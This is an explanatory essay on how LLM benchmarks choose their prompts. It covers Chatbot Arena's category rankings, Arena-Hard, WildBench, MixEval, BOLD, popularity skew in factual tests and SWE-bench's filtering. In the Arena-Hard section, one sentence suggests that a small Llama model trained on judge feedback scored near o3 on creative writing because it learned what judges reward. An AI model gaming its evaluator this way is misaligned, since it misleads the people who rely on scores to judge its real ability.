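Voters' taste is a separate problem, and a better mix of prompts would not fix it. Jung and colleagues selected 2,773 mathematical questions with a definite answer and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the responses. The two judges agreed on 2,143 pairs of responses. In 23% of these pairs only one response was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67% both were correct, and voters still named a winner 56% of the time. Voters therefore chose between two correct answers about 800 times, while correctness could have decided the vote in fewer than 500 pairs. Minimax-m1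 ranked first by votes but fourth by accuracy. Even the mathematics ranking partly measures which explanations people prefer.

Arena's current lists allow a check based on far more votes. Arena computed its November 22 software and IT list from 3,086,586 votes, so sampling error is small for any model with a reasonable share of them.

| Model | Rank on all text prompts | Rank on software and IT |
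|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |

Eleven models are in the top 15 of both the overall list and the software list. Claude Fable 5.2, eighth overall, is missing from the software top 15, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are in the software top 15 but not the overall one. The lists agree partly because a third of the overall votes are software votes, so comparing the software list with one based only on the other two thirds would show larger differences.

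The mix of prompts affects the ranking, but as in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, it mostly moves models that were already close. In Jung and colleagues' data, the rankings for 51 of the 53 categories had a correlation of 0.76 or more with the overall ranking. The overall ranking is enough for avoiding a bad model, but the category rankings are more useful when choosing between the fifth and the tenth.

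### Letting readers set the weights

Jung and colleagues propose that people who use a ranking should decide which prompts count. They built a web page that shows the tree of prompt categories beside the ranking. Readers can select whole categories, exclude clusters within them or give some more weight than others, and the ranking updates at once. They can also open the prompts behind any win rate.

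They tested the page with ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models, including engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer. In 45-minute video interviews, each participant used the page to choose one of ten models for a specific purpose, such as a tutoring chatbot or customer service for an online shop. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered for the job. Another, choosing a model for mathematics teaching, removed topics that were too advanced for the students. A third saw that Kimi had won 100% of its battles in a category but ignored the figure because it was based on so few battles.

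The interviews suggest that people with this background understand the tool and like it. They can't show that the participants chose better models, because there was no comparison group and nobody tested the chosen models on the job.

Readers who can set their own weights can choose ones that suit a favourite model. Someone promoting MiniMax, for example, would only have to select mathematics. Jung and colleagues concede that users may build in narrow objectives or the biases of their organization. The instant updates make this easier, because a reader can keep adjusting the weights until the preferred model ranks first. One participant noticed that minimax-m1 did badly at comparing decimal numbers but discounted the result because students could probably do that themselves. This may have been sound judgement about the students, but someone making excuses for a favourite model could give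 the same reason.

The overall ranking also has weights, so removing reader-chosen weights would not remove the problem. A team can protect itself fairly well by writing down its weights before looking at any ranking, ideally basing them on a count of its own users' requests. If a vendor publishes the weights behind a claim, the public gets similar protection.

Small samples are a harder problem to solve. Someone who selects five average categories from the 2025 data has about 350 decisive votes per model, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. On Arena's scale, that is around 36 rating points, slightly more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Arena has far more votes than it has released, so the company could let people select categories with a much smaller margin of error.

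### Category lists and ratings for single prompts

Arena has dealt with the mix of prompts mainly by publishing more rankings. In May 2024 it added one for hard prompts, which then made up about 20% of the total. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, dropped significantly on the hard ones. The team also built a separate automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard, from such prompts. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) recorded that by October 2024 readers could switch between more than 20 rankings, including ones for coding and for French. In November 2025 Arena added eight occupational rankings, including one for law and government and one for medicine and healthcare, and an "Expert" ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts.

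A category ranking counts only the prompts in that category. The changelog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no feature that lets readers combine categories in custom proportions. Readers who can program could do this themselves, because LMArena has published its ranking code and the 2025 votes with their category labels.

The categories also depend on the model that assigns the labels. When LMArena replaced its labelling model, the share of prompts marked as "instruction following" fell substantially. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes this drop largely to the new model being stricter.

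The overall leaderboard is still the default, and changes to the website alter how much each type of prompt counts toward it. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count the votes from them. Arena says these votes lean toward longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. It corrected for two biases it found in the new votes, a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same developer as the earlier replies. It didn't announce a correction for the different mix of prompts, so a model's overall rating can now shift slightly because the site recruits voters differently.

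The most fine-grained alternative rates chatbots on each prompt instead of by category. Researchers at Arena trained a language model that takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry rating for every chatbot on that prompt. In January 2025, a router that used this method to send each prompt to the model with the best predicted rating took first place on the overall leaderboard. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that draws on more than 5 million votes, after a test version reached first place with a score of 1,500.

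The routers are good evidence that differences between prompt types are more than noise. If one model were best for every prompt, sending some prompts to other models would not help. But Max was trained on votes from Arena's users, who then judged it, so its first place shows that it can predict what these users prefer on the prompts they tend to write. A hospital or a bank would still have to test Max on its own requests.

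## Picking difficult tasks out of chat logs for WildBench and Arena-Hard

Chatbot Arena needs thousands of human votes to rank a model, which is too slow for a developer who wants to compare new versions every week. In 2024 two teams built small automatic tests. They picked difficult requests out of chat logs and used a language model, called a judge model, to grade other models' responses. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and WildBench has 1,024 from WildChat.

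The case for using logs is that other benchmarks neglect what people do with chatbots. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) object in *WildBench* that exams such as MMLU test reasoning with multiple-choice questions, while users bring open-ended problems. They also criticize existing chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, all written by hand, and AlpacaEval's 805 include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. If no benchmark contains a type of request, that type doesn't affect any score, however common it is. A log at least contains the requests its users make often.

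*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) compares benchmarks with the ways people use language models. Miller and Tang used a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to sort the tasks where ChatGPT could save the most time into six uses: summarization, technical assistance, reviewing work, data structuring, generating new text and retrieving information. They checked these against data on four million prompts to Claude, using the 100 most frequent work tasks, which make up just over half of the total. Technical assistance was involved in 65.1% of this usage and reviewing work in 58.9% (a task can involve several uses). The benchmarks that seven AI companies report covered only three of the six uses. A wider search found tests for generating text, but none for reviewing work or for data structuring, such as converting a reference list to another citation style.

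The gap for reviewing work is probably smaller than it looks. Miller and Tang let a task count under several uses but assigned each benchmark only to the use it tests most directly. Correcting errors in software therefore counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work, while SWE-bench, in which models fix reported bugs, counts only as technical assistance. As Miller and Tang point out, the Claude data also lean toward programmers, although 88% of employees who use AI have non-technical jobs. Their study covers only the 100 most frequent tasks out of 35,014, so it can't show whether benchmarks cover rare requests.

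Shen and Guestrin (2025), in *Position*, studied "creative composition", which means writing something new under given constraints when no single answer is correct. In four earlier analyses of prompts, its share ranged from 28% for Claude to 62% for WildChat. They then grouped prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by topic and read samples from 43 topics, which together held 289,000 prompts. Existing creativity tests mostly cover fiction, often at a professional level, and they found none for business ideas, academic writing or personal application materials such as cover letters. Because some users had sent thousands of prompts for one purpose, they reported kinds of request rather than counts, so their list doesn't show how many people make each kind.

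### From a log to a small test

For Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one turn, and used software to cluster the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. It gave a prompt one point for each of these qualities it showed. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that averaged less than 5, which left just over 500 topics. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each. Running GPT-4-Turbo over the whole log cost about $500.

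Taking two prompts per topic is a form of stratified sampling, and it stops one popular question from filling the test. But because every topic has equal weight, the mix of prompts depends on how the software divided the requests into topics. One topic is image processing with OpenCV, a single programming library. A subject split into many topics this narrow gets many chances to be sampled.

Lin and colleagues started from WildChat's million conversations. They removed:

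- prompts of under 10 or over 3,000 tokens
- conversations of more than five turns
- non-English and toxic conversations
- prompts that were nearly the same as another

The WildBench team kept only the last conversation from each device, which limits the influence of people who ask for the same story for months. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale, and the team dropped tasks that all three rated easy or very easy. The team then drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. The WildChat team keeps these 1,024 tasks out of its public dataset so that developers can't train on them.

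The random draw was meant to keep the mix of task categories close to WildChat's, but the filters had already changed the pool, so the draw reproduced the filtered pool's mix instead.

The two benchmarks also grade answers differently. In Arena-Hard, the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and the 1,000 judgments yield a win rate against GPT-4-0314. For WildBench, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task, which the team reviewed. The checklist for a poetic essay on the G20 summit includes whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and contains ancient Indian historical references. The judge uses the checklist to score each answer from 1 to 10 or to compare it with answers from three baseline models.

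### What the difficulty filter keeps

The filter removes trivial prompts. Among Arena-Hard's topics, greetings averaged 2.7 points and questions about US presidents averaged 3.2, both well below the cutoff. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70B on 50 prompts at each score, and GPT-4 won more often as the score rose. A test made of high-scoring prompts can therefore distinguish between models with fewer prompts.

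But the seven qualities favor technical work. A prompt needs at least six of them to get in, so a request that needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy is excluded, however demanding it is. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, 17.9% had at least six qualities and only 0.2% had all seven. Nearly every prompt that passed therefore lacked exactly one quality, most often probably creativity, the rarest of the seven. Li and colleagues used the same criteria for Arena's hard-prompts category. In their examples, a request for the opening of a short story about a man with an iPhone in the 1930s got 3 points, while a request for instructions for mixing a nutrient solution for lettuce got 6.

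Lin and colleagues report that coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard, which they call excessive. On Arena, coding made up 25.8% of new prompts in mid-2025 and creative writing 11.7%, according to LMArena. AlpacaEval skews the other way, with more than half of its tasks seeking information, 6% involving coding and 3% involving mathematics. Lin and colleagues describe WildBench, which has 12 task categories, as more balanced than either benchmark. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria for selecting Arena-Hard prompts may favor technical subjects.

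Whether a prompt counts as hard also depends on the model that labels it. LMArena tested two labeling models on prompts that at least two of four larger models had called hard. The older one, Llama-3-70B, labeled 49% of them hard, and its replacement 60%. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of three other models and found 85.6% agreement. This suggests that the models largely agree on what is difficult, but it doesn't show that users or experts would agree with them. LMArena warned when it first announced the benchmark in April 2024 that language models could bias the choice of prompts.

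A prompt's difficulty is different from the harm a bad reply could do. "I can't do this anymore" is short and needs no specialist knowledge, but a bad reply to it could do more damage than a bad reply to any prompt about OpenCV. WildBench's minimum length would exclude it, and it would score poorly on Arena-Hard's criteria. The toxicity filter may also remove more explicit messages about self-harm. Lin and colleagues say they wanted to measure capability, and these choices are reasonable for that purpose, but they make WildBench of little use for testing rare requests where failure could do serious harm.

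### How the mix changes the results

WildBench's leaderboard from September 2024 gives separate scores for five groups of tasks, so the effect of the mix is visible.

| Model | Information | Creative | Coding | Math and data | Reasoning and planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 52.3 | 54.3 | 44.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.1 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 40.6 | 47.4 | 45.5 |
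| DeepSeek-V2-Coder | 40.0 | 40.8 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 45.7 |
| Command-R-Plus | 49.2 | 52.6 | 28.4 | 23.5 | 41.9 | 36.8 |

On WildBench, Llama-3-70B beats Claude 3 Sonnet in every category except coding and leads overall. On Arena-Hard, where coding makes up more than half of the test, the two are nearly level at 46.6% and 46.8%. One would expect that much coding to narrow the gap, though the benchmarks' different judging methods may also contribute.

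Even WildBench's overall score does not reflect the mix of requests in WildChat. The overall scores in the table fit a weighted average in which coding and reasoning count for about 26% each, math and data for 21%, information for 16% and creative tasks for 11%. In WildChat's English conversations, requests for writing outnumber requests for code by about nine to one. Reweighting the table by the five largest WildChat topics, matched as closely as possible to the five task groups, puts Command-R-Plus ahead of DeepSeek-V2-Coder by about 47 to 43, instead of 9 points behind. The match between topics and groups is rough, and WildChat's proportions are not necessarily better. But a buyer who wanted a writing assistant and chose between these two models by overall score would have picked the wrong one.

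An easy test can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. On AlpacaEval, a specially tuned version of Llama-3-8B scored 44.7%, while Llama-3-70B scored 34.4%. On WildBench the larger model won, and the smaller one came close only on information and creative tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval result to the benchmark's choice of tasks and to weaknesses in its instructions to the judge.

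### What agreement with Arena proves

Both teams defend their benchmarks by showing that the results agree with Arena's votes. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models and Arena's ranking on its hard English prompts, after adjusting both rankings for style (length and formatting). Those prompts had to pass the same seven criteria, with the same cutoff, as Arena-Hard's, so the two tests share a skew as well as a source. Without the style adjustment, the correlation with Arena's ranking on all English prompts was 93.2%.

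Lin and colleagues also measured agreement with Arena on its hard English prompts. For the top six models, the correlation was 0.98 for WildBench's comparisons with baseline models and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Six models are too few to establish a difference, since a correlation of 0.91 among six has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.99. The team also used agreement with Arena to set WildBench's penalty for long answers, which makes its agreement a slightly weaker test.

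Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval all had correlations above 0.92 with Arena across the 14 models compared, which range from GPT-4-Turbo down to the tiny Gemma-2B. One of these benchmarks is mostly coding, another is mostly requests for information, and the third is more balanced. Because all three correlate highly with Arena, the correlations can't show which mix of tasks is right. A strong model beats a very weak one on almost any prompt, so a wide range of models produces a high correlation almost automatically.

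Matching Arena's mix of prompts doesn't guarantee agreement with its rankings, either. Li and colleagues scored the 20 models on two random samples of 500 Arena prompts, which should have resembled Arena's mix more closely than Arena-Hard does. The resulting rankings correlated with Arena's at only 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.95 for Arena-Hard in the same experiment. Easy prompts that fail to separate models can't fully explain the gap, because the random samples still distinguished about 75% of model pairs with confidence, against 80.5% for Arena-Hard. But they often put the models in a different order from the voters. Perhaps the judge model and the voters favor different kinds of answers to ordinary prompts and agree more when one answer is plainly wrong.

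Agreement with Arena is good evidence that a $20 test can predict roughly where a new model will rank on Arena. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model handles other people's requests. Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench and Arena both draw on real web users, and that an exact match between the two groups of users is practically impossible. But both groups found free chatbots on websites popular with AI enthusiasts. If neither group asks much about household repairs or sends many messages in a crisis, the two rankings can agree perfectly and still be wrong about how well a model handles such requests.

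### RewardBench 2 and the tests still in use

Later builders have used logs more as a supply of fresh prompts than as a guide to proportions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test reward models, which score answers during the training of a chatbot. A reward model usually sees four answers to a prompt and has to give the correct one the highest score. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased user queries from WildChat, so they are unlikely to appear in other benchmarks or in training data. The team used classifiers and its own reading to collect about 3,000 good prompts, then cut them to 1,865 in six domains:

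| Domain | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | Users |
| Factuality | 475 | Users |
| Safety | 450 | An existing safety dataset, CoCoNot |
| Math | 183 | Users |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Users, with an added constraint |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | The team |

Malik and colleagues average the six domain scores equally, so each prompt in the ties domain counts almost five times as much as one in the focus domain. With equal weights, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and a smaller reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 78.4. Weighting by number of prompts would put Skywork ahead by about 84 to 80. Neither weighting reflects ordinary use. The team also took safety prompts from outside the logs, so it did not depend on how many WildChat contained.

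Researchers still use both 2024 benchmarks in 2026, though they mostly use a second version of Arena-Hard. That version has 500 hard prompts and 250 separate creative writing prompts, which partly fill the gap left by the original filter. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores for the two sets separately. On creative writing, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with feedback from a judge model scored 90.8%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Such a small model seems unlikely to write almost as well as o3, so the training may have taught it what judges reward. *JudgeArena* (2026) ranks models on a multilingual edition of Arena-Hard's second version, with prompts in Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese.

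WildBench is still a standard dataset in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a software framework for running benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* page lists results for 71 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning scores can still rise. At the frontier, however, attention has moved to tasks that neither chat log could supply. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* traces the shift from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples, to agentic tasks run in closed environments called sandboxes.

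## Taking test prompts from scraped web text in MixEval and BOLD

Web pages are easier to get than chat logs because anyone can download them in bulk, and far more people write them. Two test sets from the 2020s use them differently. MixEval, a capability test, uses questions found on web pages to choose its exam questions. BOLD, a behaviour test, cuts off Wikipedia sentences after a few words and checks whether models complete them in a biased way.

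### How MixEval turns web questions into a test

Exams such as MMLU are cheap to mark because their questions have definite answers, but their builders chose the subjects. Chatbot Arena takes its prompts from users, but at five cents a vote, ranking a single model there would cost about $2,936. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a realistic mix of questions with cheap marking.

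The MixEval team took its queries from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The open model Vicuna-33B picked out about 20,000 possible user queries from part of the archive, GPT-4 labelled which ones were genuine, and the team trained Vicuna further on these labels. The trained version found 2 million queries in the whole archive. In the team's own tests, it caught more than 99% of real queries, and more than 98% of the text it flagged was a real query. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered the results and kept queries that need only text.

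These web queries have no answer key, so the tested models answer similar questions from 18 existing benchmarks instead. A program uses an embedding model to find the benchmark question most similar to each query. The resulting test has 4,000 questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo compares each response with the reference answer. A run takes about 6% of the time and money that MMLU does.

Quiz questions from TriviaQA make up 31.2% of MixEval, while 21.4% comes from MMLU and 12.4% from DROP, a reading comprehension test. Larger benchmarks tend to supply more matches, so these shares partly reflect each benchmark's size.

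### The query map and the agreement with Arena

Ni and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 queries from each benchmark and chat log and placed them on a two-dimensional map, where queries on similar subjects lie close together. GPT-4 summarized the subjects in each of 16 regions. Programming and mathematics are at the top of the map, and social interactions are at the bottom. Prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena lie higher than the web queries, toward the technical subjects, and those from Arena-Hard are even more technical. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, matched the web queries most closely.

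Ni and colleagues attribute this to the number of users. ChatGPT had 100 million users by mid-2023 and the internet had 5.4 billion, while the other chat logs had about 0.2 million or fewer. But the larger figures count everyone who could have contributed. Only some ChatGPT users shared their conversations, and many internet users never post a question on a public page. The map shows that two self-selected sources cover similar subjects, which is weaker evidence that either represents the public.

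MixEval's ranking of models has a correlation of 0.93 with Arena's. As with WildBench and Arena-Hard, including a wide range of models raises the correlation. Among the ten models in the published results with the highest Arena ratings, it is only about 0.66.

MixEval's agreement with Arena also doesn't show that its mix of web queries is right, because Arena's own prompts are more technical. Other results suggest that matching subjects is not enough. BoolQ, whose yes/no questions come from Google searches, correlates with Arena at only 0.37, while the school mathematics problems in GSM8K reach 0.78. The team also built a test that took the same share of questions from each benchmark as MixEval but drew them at random. It agreed with Arena much less than MixEval did, and hardly more than a test with equal numbers from every benchmark. So the benefit comes from which questions the matching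 selects within each benchmark, perhaps because they differ in difficulty from randomly drawn ones.

### The harder version

The best models scored about 88% on MixEval, which left little room to tell them apart. For MixEval-Hard, Ni and colleagues gave each question i a difficulty score

ξ_i = Σ_j μ_j × A_ij

where μ_j is the accuracy of model j on the whole test, and A_ij is 1 if that model got question i wrong and 0 otherwise. A question that strong models miss therefore scores higher than one that only weak models miss. The team drew 1,000 questions, favouring high scores, and rejected any draw that would have moved the set too far from MixEval's mix of subjects.

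That last step improves on Arena-Hard, whose difficulty filter made the test far more technical than its source. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.9 on MixEval to 64.7 on MixEval-Hard. The correlation with Arena rose to 0.96 overall and is still about 0.92 among the ten top-rated models.

Choosing questions that strong models get wrong also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. One MixEval question asks how many men Elizabeth Taylor divorced. The listed answer is seven, but she divorced only six of her seven husbands. The other died in a plane crash while they were married. Two models answered six and were marked wrong. Ni and colleagues found few such errors and consider their effect negligible.

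### Web questions and requests to a chatbot

MixEval assumes that questions on web pages resemble what people ask a chatbot. This is plausible for factual questions. But someone who posts a question in public is writing for strangers, so the question usually has to make sense on its own, and it can't reveal anything too private.

MixEval questions are typically complete and about 23 tokens long, but requests to a chatbot often look different. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, analyzed 2,000 English prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. About 56% continued an earlier exchange and relied on its context. Some were sentence fragments, and others were pasted text with no instruction. The share of prompts that didn't state the requested action rose by 14.9 percentage points from 2023 to 2025.

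According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT involve changing text the user supplies. Few people would post a work email on a public page to have it rewritten.

Questions on web pages probably resemble searches more than ordinary chats. *Search Arena* (2025) compared ordinary Arena prompts with prompts sent to chatbots that search the web. Requests for current facts made up 61% of the search prompts and 25% of the ordinary ones, while creative writing made up 5% and 20%.

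Matching would change even a perfect sample of requests, because the program replaces each one with the most similar benchmark question that meets a length condition, however poor the match. A request for a cover letter might become an exam question about employment law. Ni and colleagues don't release the raw web queries, partly because some may be toxic or sensitive and partly to keep future versions unpredictable, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. They acknowledge that errors in detection, Common Crawl's collection methods and the habits of web users all bias the test. MixEval is an inexpensive way to test knowledge and reasoning, but a high score is little evidence that a model can edit a letter or answer the tenth message in a conversation.

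### Wikipedia openings in BOLD

Some earlier tests of bias used sentences that researchers or paid workers had written to provoke stereotypes. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, worried that such prompts would misrepresent how much bias a model shows on more natural text. They took sentences from English Wikipedia that mention a profession, person, religion or political ideology near the beginning, and kept only the first six to nine words as prompts, such as "A flight nurse is a registered".

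BERT, GPT-2 and three settings of a model called CTRL completed the prompts. Automatic classifiers then scored the completions and the original Wikipedia sentences for qualities such as negative sentiment, toxicity and whether the text was about a man or a woman. Before scoring, the team replaced names and group labels with neutral words to reduce the effect of the classifiers' own biases.

| Domain | Prompts | Share |
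|---|---|---|
| Profession | 10,195 | 43.1% |
| Race | 7,657 | 32.3% |
| Gender | 3,204 | 13.5% |
| Political ideology | 1,984 | 8.4% |
| Religious and spiritual beliefs | 639 | 2.7% |

These shares depend on how many suitable sentences the chosen Wikipedia pages contained. An evaluator who averages over all 23,679 prompts gives professions 16 times as much weight as religion. If a model's rate of negative completions rises from 10% to 20% on religion prompts alone, the pooled rate rises by 0.27 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points if the same increase occurs on profession prompts alone.

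Dhamala and colleagues report most of their results by group, which shows differences that pooling would hide. One of the classifiers labelled 629 of GPT-2's completions about professions as male and 288 as female, which suggests an overall male skew. The skew was larger in science and technology, with 146 male and 19 female, but reversed in healthcare and medicine, with 43 male and 68 female. The model reproduced two familiar stereotypes that partly cancel out in a pooled count.

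In BOLD, a classifier labeled fewer than 0.5% of texts in any domain or from any source as toxic. The rate was 0.30% for texts about African Americans, 0.19% for European Americans and 0.08% for Asian Americans. All these rates may be too low, since the classifier missed about a third of the texts that human raters called toxic. Encyclopedia sentences are also unlikely to prompt abusive text, so a low rate on BOLD does not predict the rate on hostile prompts.

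Reporting results by group can't make up for having too few prompts about some groups. BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism, which had the lowest rate of negative sentiment of any religion, at 1.38%. Those prompts yield 72 texts across five model setups and Wikipedia's own sentences, so the rate corresponds to one negative text. If a new model completed all 12 prompts without a negative text, the formula from the first section would rule out only rates above 22%. The race domain is also uneven, with 4,839 prompts about European Americans and 103 about Hispanic and Latino Americans. The 0.16% toxicity rate for Hispanic and Latino Americans also comes from one text.

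### Popular subjects in factual questions

People write more, and ask more questions, about famous subjects than obscure ones. Scraped questions are therefore more often about well-known people and places, which also appear more often in models' training data. A test built from such questions will overestimate how well a model answers questions about less famous subjects.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) was an early paper to point out that popular subjects dominate existing question sets such as Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. The researchers built PopQA by sampling facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turning them into about 14,000 questions with fixed templates. They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are a fairly good proxy for what models have read, since *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular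 Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and how familiar 22 models were with a name.

On PopQA as a whole, GPT-3 answered 35% of questions correctly and the smaller GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%, so GPT-3's lead fell from ten points to three. Retrieving a Wikipedia passage for the models helped most on rare subjects, where even a small model with a passage beat GPT-3 without one.

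Later models have far more factual knowledge, but the gap remains. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two smaller models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided each class into three tiers with equal shares of its Wikipedia page views. The top tier for rivers contains just 81 of the 40,914 that have an English page. A program split the responses into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of facts in GPT-5's English responses that Wikipedia supported.

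| Subject | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

GPT-5 scores about 62% when rivers are weighted by page views, and 55% in the study's own sample, where 719 of the 1,000 rivers are in the least viewed tier. The weighted score is better for predicting what a typical reader gets, and the sample score is better for someone whose work involves obscure rivers. Both scores depend on the checking method. When Braslavski and colleagues gave the checker additional search results, the gap between the top and bottom tiers shrank from 14–25 points to 8–14, mostly because the scores for popular subjects fell.

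*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines why rare facts are harder for models. It counts a fact as stored if the model can complete it in its original Wikipedia context. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. When asked ordinary questions about the stored facts, without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. A test's skew toward popular facts therefore matters less, but still matters, for models that reason first.

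The effect also varies between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the known facts about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct hardly changed. Llama 4 Scout produced few facts at any level of popularity.

MixEval probably has some of this skew, because TriviaQA is its largest component. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) uses TriviaQA to represent common facts and PopQA to represent obscure ones. Ni and colleagues don't report results by popularity, so the size of the effect on MixEval's scores is unknown.

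### Text the model has already read

Developers train language models on large amounts of public web text, so a model may have seen a scraped prompt before. This is a particular problem for BOLD, which takes its prompts from Wikipedia. BERT's training data included English Wikipedia, and CTRL has a setting that imitates it. BERT and this CTRL setting gave milder completions than GPT-2 and the two CTRL settings based on Reddit discussions, and Dhamala and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the difference. A model that continues a Wikipedia sentence in Wikipedia's style can look unbiased on BOLD but behave differently when a user asks for its opinion of a religion.

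Private chat logs are safer in this respect until someone publishes them or a developer trains on them. To limit the problem, MixEval draws a new batch of web queries for each version. Across five versions, about 85% of the benchmark questions differed between any two, while a model's score typically varied by only about 0.4 points. Changing the questions makes it harder to train for one particular version. But every version draws on the same 18 public benchmarks, so a model trained on all of them has an advantage on each new version. Ni and colleagues plan to add newly released benchmarks to the pool.

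## Scraped GitHub issues in SWE-bench compared with real coding sessions

Tests of coding agents (models that read, edit and run code) also rely on scraped text. The best-known, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store projects, or repositories, and discuss changes to them. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a public ticket describing the problem. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers accept or reject it.

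### From a pull request to a test task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and kept a pull request only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

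For each task, the model gets the issue text and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests. Its solution counts as correct if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

The filters are there because the issue supplies the request given to the model and the tests make automatic grading possible. But the filters also exclude a lot of ordinary work, such as explaining code, planning a change or fixing a problem nobody reported. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a newer collection of 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, reports that requiring both a linked issue and tests shrinks the pool by nearly a factor of ten. The project therefore also generates task descriptions from pull requests.

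The filters also changed the mix of projects:

| Repository | Share of pull requests | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 18.2% | 37.1% |
| SymPy | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| scikit-learn | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| Sphinx | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Matplotlib | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| pytest | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| xarray | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Astropy | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Pylint | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Requests | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| seaborn | 1.1% | 1.0% |
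| Flask | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Django, a framework for building websites, has twice the share of the tasks that it had of the original pull requests, partly because 17% of its pull requests met the conditions on issues and tests, compared with 6% of Matplotlib's. It counts 77 times as much in the average score as Flask, another web framework. This imbalance may affect models' scores more than their ranking, because Jimenez and colleagues found that the models they tested did well and badly on much the same repositories. Those models solved very few tasks, though, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

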